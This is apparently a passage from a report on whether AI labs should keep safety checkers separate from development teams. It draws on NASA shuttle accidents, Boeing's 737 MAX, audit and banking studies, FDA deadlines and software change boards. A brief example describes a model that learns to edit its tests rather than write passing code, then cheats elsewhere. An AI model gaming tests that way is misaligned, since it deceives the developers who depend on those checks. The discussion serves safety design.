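The reporting lines were only part of the problem. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and then cut safety staff, apparently because it expected routine flights to need less checking. In 1983 it stopped requiring its centres to report flight-safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers, which helped keep warnings from senior managers. The head of safety at Johnson Space Center in Houston had submitted this change to streamline the system.

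The safety staff also missed a pattern in their own data. In the shuttle's first nine flights, NASA found damage to only one O-ring in the boosters' field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had such damage. Nobody had assembled the figures, though Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality at Marshall, admitted that once someone did, the trend "just jumps off the page at you".

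A likely cause of the seal damage was a leak test in which technicians pumped gas into the joints. NASA had doubled the pressure, which blew holes in the putty that protected the seals. Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, had heard that the higher pressure would reduce the damage. A safety office with a different boss might have been more willing to correct him, but someone there would still have had to plot the damage against the pressure to see that he was wrong.

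NASA also had a more independent check, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and no more than four of its nine members could come from NASA. The panel studied so many subjects, including landing gear, tyres and spare parts, that its independence did little to help it catch the faulty booster seal. The commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked into the booster joints.

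### Columbia and the space station deadline

After Challenger, NASA created a separate headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality, with its own associate administrator. On paper, this fixed much of what the commission had criticised.

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB (2003), blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article, the organisational causes the board listed included schedule pressure and years of tight resources. John Logsdon told PBS that the shuttle's budget and workforce had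 each shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

NASA had promised to launch a connecting module by 19 February 2004 that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, and its credibility with the White House and Congress depended on meeting that deadline. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. By the time Columbia flew, the schedule had no slack, so a problem on one flight would delay those that followed.

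Foam had broken off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue, much as they had once got used to damaged O-rings. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. The programme didn't classify this as a serious anomaly and put off the analysis until after Columbia's launch.

Engineers who studied film of Columbia's launch couldn't tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The accident investigation board counted three separate requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, and ended the effort when she couldn't find anyone. The engineers had sent their own request through the engineering managers at Johnson instead of the mission's chain of command, so it didn't count as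 a requirement. They also had to show that the damage might be serious before they could get the images that would have shown whether it was. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an angry email about the refusal but never sent it.

Ham was also due to help manage the launch of the next mission. A serious finding about foam would have delayed that launch, so the schedule gave her no reason to investigate further. She may well have sincerely believed, as most of her colleagues did, that the foam was harmless.

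Safety staff attended both the engineers' meetings and the management team's, but they didn't press for the images or pass on the engineers' doubts. The board attributed this silence partly to the safety organisation's dependence on the shuttle programme for funding. The safety organisation also lacked the means to do its own detailed analysis, so it mostly had to accept the programme's. The headquarters office wrote policy but didn't command the safety staff at the centres. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that most of the important functions of NASA's safety programme had disappeared or gone to contractors.

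NASA discovered the foam strike the day after launch but never found out what it had done to the wing. The engineers' doubts didn't reach the management team with any force. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been possible, though very risky, if NASA had recognised the damage early enough. The crew might have been saved if NASA had properly answered the first request for images.

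### How the Navy separates safety from schedules

CAIB compared NASA with three organisations that had managed high risks well. Two were part of the US Navy, which set up the SUBSAFE programme in response to the loss of the submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people on board.

SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface in an emergency. For each part, the shipyard must have written evidence that the material and the work meet the requirements. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and delivery date can't waive those requirements unless separate technical and safety authorities agree. The programme's narrow scope probably helps, because its inspectors know exactly which pipes and welds to check, while NASA's advisory panel had the whole shuttle to review.

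The second Navy organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on the Navy's ships from design to disposal. It is more like an integrated team, because it relies less on a separate safety department and expects the engineers who work on a reactor to answer for its safety. But Naval Reactors as a whole is separate from the commanders who need a ship at sea by a certain date. Its managers also have to look for objections when nobody volunteers one. That seems an obvious rule for NASA to have copied after Challenger. Naval Reactors itself taught the Challenger accident to thousands of its own people.

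The board recommended that NASA create an independent authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly despite an unmet requirement. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with "line authority over all levels of safety oversight", as quoted by Spaceflight Now.

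Control over waivers mattered most. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, told Flight International that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had formally classed the O-ring damage as a reason not to launch. Mulloy, who was responsible for delivering the boosters, waived this restriction for six flights in a row, and his superiors didn't know the restriction existed.

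### How an independent authority can lose its credibility

NASA set up its Independent Technical Authority around the beginning of 2005. The chief engineer led it and appointed technical warrant holders, senior experts who each controlled the requirements for one system or discipline. The warrant holders had their own budgets and chain of command. Much of the daily work fell to trusted agents, engineers who also worked on the projects the authority was checking.

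NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work out how this could go wrong. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the computer simulation they built. Its nine connected parts include the launch rate, the safety budget, staff skills, the age of the shuttles and the authority itself. A change in one part alters the others over the following months. For example, a run of successful launches raises expectations, which increases the pressure to launch and draws money away from safety.

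The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, varying the conditions around the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its credibility rose quickly and then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent.

The collapse begins with too much work. Suppose the authority's staff can properly investigate 20 incidents a month, and 25 arrive. They hurry, and a fifth of the repairs they approve don't work. The next month, those five incidents come back along with 25 new ones, so the staff have 30 and hurry even more. Their decisions get worse, managers stop respecting the authority, and good engineers no longer want to join it. After an accident, the simulated NASA puts more money into safety, but by then the authority has too little influence to use it well. Its overworked staff issue waivers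 so the shuttles can keep flying.

The authority also declines in the successful runs, though much more slowly. Years without an accident make safety look like a solved problem, so money moves elsewhere and the analyses get worse.

The number of accumulated waivers was a poor early warning because it grew only after risk had started to rise. The number of open investigations rose sooner. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the best signs would be whether the authority could still recruit the most respected engineers. An AI lab could easily track this by counting how many of its strongest researchers apply to join the safety team and how many leave it.

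The study also found a weakness in NASA's design. The warrant holders didn't answer to the projects, but the trusted agents did, and so did many of the people who wrote the safety analyses. An expert who relies on a busy project engineer for information is less independent than they appear on the organisation chart.

The simulation is much more useful as a list of ways to fail than as a forecast of how likely the real authority was to succeed. The share of good runs depends on which links the researchers put in the model and how far they varied the numbers. In an earlier version, they represented an independent authority by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, so risk was bound to fall, and it did. The successful runs also had a serious accident or incident around month 850, or about 71 years in, but the real shuttles flew for only 30 years.

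### What NASA did with the authority

The shuttle returned to flight in July 2005. According to SpaceRef, some members of the group that oversaw NASA's preparations had already written that they saw problems with rigour, risk, requirements and leadership "numerous times" in their dealings with the agency. Foam came off the tank again during the launch but missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped shuttle flights for another year.

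From 2006, NASA ran much of the new engineering authority through its field centres instead of a central corps of warrant holders. Separate safety and medical authorities worked alongside it. Engineers who disagreed with a project manager could still appeal to someone outside the project. The change brought the authority closer to the people with the most expertise, but gave more influence to centre directors, who want their centres' projects to succeed.

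The arrangement was seriously tested in June 2006, before the next launch. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to endorse the flight because more foam might break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had a refuge, and they didn't appeal. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

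This was a big improvement on the night before the Challenger launch. The two objections reached the top of the agency in writing and intact, and the person who overruled them had to explain his decision. But NASA's most senior safety officials could still only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much the same advisory role with the company's chief executive. One difference is that outsiders learned about the disagreement at NASA within days.

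### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they dealt with it directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and managed their work, while the FAA supervised the unit they belonged to. The employees, called authorised representatives, could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions.

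This arrangement gave the representatives excellent access and expertise but poor job protection. They also had to satisfy both the FAA and their company's managers. A representative who delayed an approval would annoy the managers, who worked nearby, and would please the FAA only if it learned of the delay.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. Its software included a system called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings repeatedly set off MCAS until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

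In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some authorised representatives knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. A representative also knew that a warning light for disagreement between the plane's sensors didn't work on most of the MAX fleet, and the FAA didn't hear about that either. The people closest to the design had found both problems, but the arrangement failed to get that information to the FAA.

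The committee also described heavy schedule and cost pressure. Boeing kept a countdown clock in a MAX programme conference room. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, so its staff had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the MAX factory, urged his superiors to pause production because the workers were exhausted and falling behind. Boeing raised production instead. Investigators didn't blame the crashes on factory mistakes, so Pierson's warning is better evidence of how Boeing treated objections than of what caused the crashes.

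In an internal survey from November 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered one company at one time, and the committee had no comparable figures from manufacturers where nothing went wrong. Still, fear of reporting is a serious problem among people whose job is to report, and some of the most frightened may have chosen not to answer.

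Boeing managers didn't set the pay of the FAA's own staff, but that didn't guarantee that the FAA would act on its staff's safety concerns. FAA specialists wanted Boeing to better protect the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, and the committee found that FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected.

### Boeing's new reporting lines

In September 2019 Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the company's chief engineer instead of to the heads of the businesses that sold the planes. It also created a central safety organisation and a board safety committee. Engineers who delayed a plane would now have a boss who wasn't responsible for delivering it, although the chief engineer still worked for the chief executive, who was responsible for deliveries.

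In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act on the agency's behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. It also ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture.

In February 2024, more than four years after Boeing changed its reporting lines, the panel reported that the new structure had reduced the chances of interference and retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still affect the representatives' pay and the order in which they were furloughed, or sent home without pay. The panel also found a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed, and some employees still doubted that they could report problems without consequences.

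Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The accident shows that a company can reform one set of checks while another gets worse, but because it was a manufacturing failure, it doesn't show whether the new reporting lines for design engineers were working.

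The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 it took away Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificates for new MAX planes. It returned part of that right in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This could make a good experiment, because if FAA inspectors consistently found more faults in their weeks than Boeing's did in theirs, differences between the planes would be unlikely to explain it. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees are still doing the regulator's work in 2026.

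### What accident investigations leave out

The Challenger investigation shows the danger of learning only from failures. The Rogers Commission plotted O-ring damage against temperature in two ways. The first graph included only the flights with damage, which had happened at both low and high temperatures, so cold seemed to make little difference. The second graph added the flights without damage, which provided much of the evidence that cold was dangerous. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

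Accident reports on safety offices have the same gap as the first graph, because they don't show how often organisations without accidents were set up the same way. If safety staff worked for the people they were checking in eight disasters out of ten, but also at eight out of ten companies without disasters, the reporting line wouldn't help predict which companies have accidents. NASA flew 24 successful shuttle missions before Challenger with much the same safety offices that the commission condemned, and there were no hearings on those missions. The Columbia board's examples have the opposite problem, because it picked the Navy's programmes for their good records and didn't look for organisations with equally independent authorities and bad records.

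Investigators also review warnings already knowing the outcome. After a shuttle has broken up, the one memo about the seals stands out from thousands of others about problems that caused no harm. A manager who postponed the launch every time an engineer was worried might never have launched a shuttle. To judge how NASA handled warnings, one would need to know how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

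The Columbia accident is enough to show that a separate headquarters safety office doesn't guarantee a check, and the 737 MAX accidents show that giving people a legal duty to a regulator doesn't guarantee one either. Investigators can also follow a warning from one meeting to the next to learn how it got lost, but these accidents can't show how often a different reporting line would have prevented that.

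Safe years after a reform are also weak evidence that it worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. Even if the reforms had left the risk at two in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a 68% chance of completing those 22 without a loss.

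## Do independent checkers do better when it is measured?

Independent checkers have mostly done better in the few industries where researchers could measure their work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limits after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. At a European bank, mortgage defaults fell by more than half when loans needed approval from a risk manager as well as the salesperson. But most of these studies compare an independent check with a corrupt one or with no check. AI labs are choosing between a separate safety team and an integrated one, and there is much less evidence on that choice.

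### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The regulator could revoke an auditor's licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win work.

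Factories that reported what they paid for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably making up at least part of their data.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for the new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The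 more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories still under the old system. The auditors reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, but the colleges found them within the limit at only 41%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

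Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and their readings were 18 points less likely to show compliance at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, which no longer chose or paid them. Because these were the same firms, the improvement can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system.

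The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings varied. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

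However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it rarely took severe action against less polluting factories. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

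About three in ten factories filed no audit report at all in a given year, and the new system didn't change that.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced all the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from stopping factories from choosing their auditors.

The evidence on the other parts is weaker. When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling as the factories cleaned up. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The surprise visits may have helped too. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately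 when a college had recently checked one of their factories.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked, because without repeat measurements an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that repeat measurements probably wouldn't have been enough either, because if factories had still chosen their auditors, lenient ones would still have won business.

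The auditors did not work for the factories under either system, and an organisation chart would have shown them as independent even when they were inventing data. A lab that only moves its safety team out of the research organisation would be copying a small part of the Gujarat reform. To copy more of it, the lab would have to give the team a budget that developers can't cut, have someone else repeat a random sample of its tests, and promote evaluators for being accurate.

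The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They followed the factories for only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have found ways to collude with the colleges that checked them.

### Risk managers at a European bank

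A bank's loan officers have a problem much like that of an AI lab's developers. The officers' bonuses depend on how much they lend, but the harm from a bad loan appears later. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied a bank where risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers also had stop authority, meaning they made the final decision on loans that needed their approval.

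Berg studied about 75,000 mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011. At first, risk managers reviewed only loans for more than the value of the home. In May 2009 the bank extended the reviews to some smaller loans for borrowers with poor credit ratings. Among loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value, a borrower rated 6 (1 is the best) now needed a risk manager's approval, but a borrower rated 5 didn't. Berg's 2014 working paper gives the share of these loans that defaulted within two years.

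| Date of application | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 | 9.36% (no review) | 14.15% (no review) |
| From May 2009 | 4.36% (no review) | 2.54% (reviewed) |

Defaults fell in both groups, partly because the economy improved. Before the change, the riskier borrowers had defaulted about one and a half times as often as the safer ones. If that ratio had held, about 6.6% of the riskier borrowers would have defaulted after the change, but the actual rate was about 60% lower. Berg's full estimates, which adjust for other differences between borrowers and loans, are similar.

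The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed, so they didn't achieve this by refusing nearly everyone. The bank also expected them to accept a certain share. Berg's rough calculation suggests that the loans they rejected would have lost the bank money. Loan officers may also have put forward fewer of their worst applications because they expected someone to check them.

Loan officers could avoid the reviews because they entered the figures that determined whether a loan needed one. Berg could see both their first and final entries, and used the first to correct for any manipulation. In Berg's regression tables, the estimated fall in the default rate is 3.3 percentage points without this correction and 2.9 with it. The corrected estimate is much less certain and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

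According to *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, such manipulation was widespread among loan officers, and low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They may have been trying to reach an annual target, which would make this another effect of a deadline. An AI lab has the same weakness if it sends a model for extra review only when the model's score passes a threshold and lets the developers choose which version to test or which prompts to use.

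### Was it the independence or the second look?

Berg attributes the fall in defaults to the risk managers' incentives. The risk managers saw the same documents as the loan officers and never met the borrowers. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, but nobody had included the cost of repairs. Unlike the risk manager, the loan officer had a reason to overlook this.

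Berg also considered whether the risk managers were simply more experienced. If they were, their reviews should have helped inexperienced loan officers most, but the effect was about the same for experienced ones. This is a fairly weak test, because it doesn't measure the risk managers' own skill and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

More importantly, the study didn't test a second reviewer who was also paid to lend. Another loan officer might have noticed the missing repairs too. The study is good evidence for having a second person who can say no, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit would disappear if that person worked in sales.

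DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, raised a different objection when he discussed the paper at a conference. The bank extended its reviews during a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high, and he asked why it hadn't done so in the preceding boom. The reviews might not be worth their cost in good times. Berg's data also couldn't show how the reviews affected the bank's earnings, growth or the number of loan officers who quit.

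DeYoung defended the division of labour, arguing that paying loan officers for volume makes sense in a business that depends on sales, as long as the bank pays someone else to weed out the mistakes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model leads to much the same advice.

### The status of risk managers at American banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored 72 large American banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, on the strength and independence of their risk management. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover the board's risk committee, including how often it met.

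During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits, and their shares lost less on their worst days. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with losses about 11% smaller on those days. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with losses 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method.

These results are better evidence about status than about reporting lines, because the score doesn't include who the chief risk officer reported to. Creating the post wasn't enough to protect a bank, since all of the banks had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, and some still did badly in the crisis. An AI lab that only appoints a head of safety should therefore get less credit than one that also makes the job senior and well paid.

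Cautious banks might also take fewer risks and give their risk managers more power, without that power being what reduces the risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. The comparison removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a bank that became more cautious one year could still have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer together. Further tests suggested that such changes can't explain the whole link, though they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

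Newer evidence on American banks is also indirect. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd Frank Act* (2023) examined a 2010 law meant to make the financial system safer. Complex banking groups affected by the law took more credit risk afterwards. The paper suggests weaker and less independent risk management as one possible explanation, alongside poorer lending and less monitoring of loans. This suggests that outside regulation doesn't necessarily strengthen the checks inside a company.

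### Two teams judging the same thing

A better test for AI labs would give the same work to two checkers, one closer to the business than the other. Credit-rating agencies come close to this. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's (2011) study of one such agency, where an internal surveillance team and a more business-oriented ratings team both judged complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later cut. Both teams worked for the same company, so this case is closer to the choice facing an AI lab than the Gujarat experiment is. But the surveillance team may have had newer information or different skills, so its distance from the business might not fully explain its greater accuracy.

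Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the idea that the money influenced the ratings, because there is no obvious reason why a simple difference in method would matter more when more business was at stake.

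*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) compared software development with and without an independent verification team, and reported that the team helped to find faults earlier. Finding faults earlier would help a lab with ten days left. As at the bank, though, the comparison was with having no extra team, so some of the benefit could have come from having more people look for faults.

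### Drug reviewers with a deadline

All of these checkers were somewhat independent of the people they were checking, but none of the studies tested what happens when the checkers run short of time. Research on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest. The FDA's reviewers don't work for the companies whose drugs they assess, and the agency can refuse to approve a drug. Since 1992 it has also had review deadlines, which it accepted in return for fees from the drug companies.

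*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. Some of these problems led to new warnings, and others to withdrawal from the market. The FDA challenged the accuracy of the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data but stood by their main conclusion.

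A later study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), also found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these approvals were followed by more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers have the most evidence to discuss.

The results are hard to interpret because nobody assigned the deadlines at random. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early and take until the last week to approve a worrying one. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if the deadline didn't affect reviewers' judgement. Withdrawals are also rare, so a few misclassified drugs can change the estimate a lot, which is why the dispute over the data mattered.

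If the deadlines did cause some of the harm, separation from the developers doesn't protect checkers who also have to meet a deadline. An AI lab could move its evaluators out of the research organisation, give them a veto and still get rushed decisions if they had to finish within ten days. The drug studies don't show that an integrated team would do better, because the FDA had no integrated team to compare with.

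### Checking without a known standard

The auditors in Gujarat had an advantage over AI evaluators. The law set a limit for each pollutant, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, and a college could measure the same chimney again to see whether the auditor had told the truth. The bank had no such limit, but across thousands of loans it learned within two years which borrowers had stopped paying.

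In the ten-day case, a second team could repeat the automated biology test to check the score. That would catch a tester who had misreported it, but the lab still wouldn't know whether the model's answers could help a beginner. If the model caused no attack in the next two years, the lab wouldn't know whether the tester had been wrong or people had been lucky.

The Gujarat results therefore apply best to questions with a clear answer, such as whether a filter blocks 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, and less well to ambiguous evidence. Independence may matter more when the evidence is ambiguous, because a vague standard gives people who want to launch more room to read the result favourably. But a vague standard also makes it harder for an independent checker to win an argument and increases the checker's dependence on developers who know how the model was trained. None of these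 studies can show which effect is larger.

The bank's reviews were also much easier to fit into a schedule than AI evaluations are. A risk manager usually decided within a day or two because the income statement and home valuation already existed, while an AI evaluator often has to produce the evidence before judging it.

Random assignment would also need some changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. A lab's training and monitoring systems probably take at least as long to learn as a company's accounts. An outside group assigned to a new lab for every release could spend much of its four or ten days learning those systems.

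Labs could partly make up for the missing standard by creating problems whose answers they already know. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A lab could train 20 copies of a model, each with a different dangerous flaw, mix them with ordinary copies, and give the whole set to a separate team and an integrated team, each with the same chips and ten days.

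Suppose the integrated team found 16 of the flaws but dismissed five as unimportant, while the separate team found 12 and reported them all. The integrated team would be better at finding problems, but decision-makers would hear about one more from the separate team. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A team that knows it is in an exercise also has no launch to protect, so the lab would have to hide some of the flawed copies among the models it was really preparing to release, and make sure none reached customers.

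## Which safety work is better done inside the development team?

AI labs should probably put safety work that changes a model inside the development team, along with most everyday testing. People outside that team should run the final tests for rare, severe dangers and decide whether a model is safe enough. Much of the evidence for integrating safety work comes from ordinary software, where surveys link outside approval to slower releases but not to fewer failures.

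### The case for integration

A lab makes many of its safety choices during training, before it has a finished model to test. Suppose developers reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests. The model may learn to edit the tests instead, and then cheat at other tasks. A safety researcher who works with the developers could notice this in the first week and help them rewrite the reward. An evaluator who first sees the finished model can measure how often it cheats, but by then the lab has to retrain it or try to correct the behavior.

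O'Reilly's *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft* notes that a software defect costs much more to correct when someone finds it late, and most of all after release. The work required also affects whether anybody acts on a finding. If removing some dangerous documents from the training data takes a day before training and six weeks of retraining afterwards, an executive is much more likely to agree to it beforehand. A separate team that finds the same problem after training might not be able to get it fixed.

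Outsiders also know less about the model. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a research group that surveys software teams, warns that approvers far removed from a change might not understand its implications. In an AI lab, the developers know which data they added last month and which tests resemble the model's training tasks. An evaluator from another department has to ask them for this information and may not know which questions to ask.

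A separate team is also easy to ignore. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) describes this problem as "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff raise doubts about a plan but have little to offer when managers ask how to reduce the danger without missing their targets. Managers come to see them as an obstacle, leave them out of real decisions and keep them busy compiling statistics. An engineer on the development team who says a filter is weak can also help strengthen it.

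Developers may also start to treat safety as the separate team's job, and blame that team if a model it approved does harm. *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who complained that safety bureaucracies turn an ethical responsibility of the people doing the work into "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". The essay applies this criticism to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but notes that the comparison is imperfect because the team did core research.

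In May 2024, after OpenAI had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation, several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start. One reason was that it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Having OpenAI's chief scientist as one of the team's leaders evidently hadn't settled their concern. Holmes thought critics still had good reason to be sceptical of the move, since the new structure seemed to give the chief executive, Sam Altman, more direct power. OpenAI gave a more practical reason for merging its safety teams into research in July 2026, saying that faster releases had made coordination harder.

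### Does outside approval make software more reliable?

Many companies don't let a team change important software until someone outside the team approves, often a committee called a change advisory board. Like a separate safety team, the board is supposed to catch problems that the developers missed or preferred not to see.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim examined outside approval of changes in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, using surveys from 2014 to 2017. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release management software, quotes their results. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to release a change, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes were no less likely to fail.

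DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) reports a later survey of almost 1,000 people. DevOps brings together the people who write software and the people who keep it running. DORA sorted teams into four groups by how often they released changes, how long changes took to reach users, how many changes failed and how quickly they restored service. In the weakest group, 46% to 60% of changes failed, compared with 15% or less in the other three. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the weakest group if significant changes needed approval from a board or a senior manager.

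DORA found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures. Its data supported the idea that approval could increase them by slowing work down, which leads teams to release changes in larger batches that are more likely to fail.

The figure of 2.6 makes outside approval look worse than it probably is. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a committee is bound to slow a team down. DORA also observes that organisations often add approvals after a release has gone badly, so failures may lead to boards as well as boards leading to failures. This could even hide a real benefit, because if the companies with the worst failures set up boards, and the boards brought them back to average, a survey would find no difference between companies with and without boards.

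*Implementing technology change*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million software and system changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none that year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

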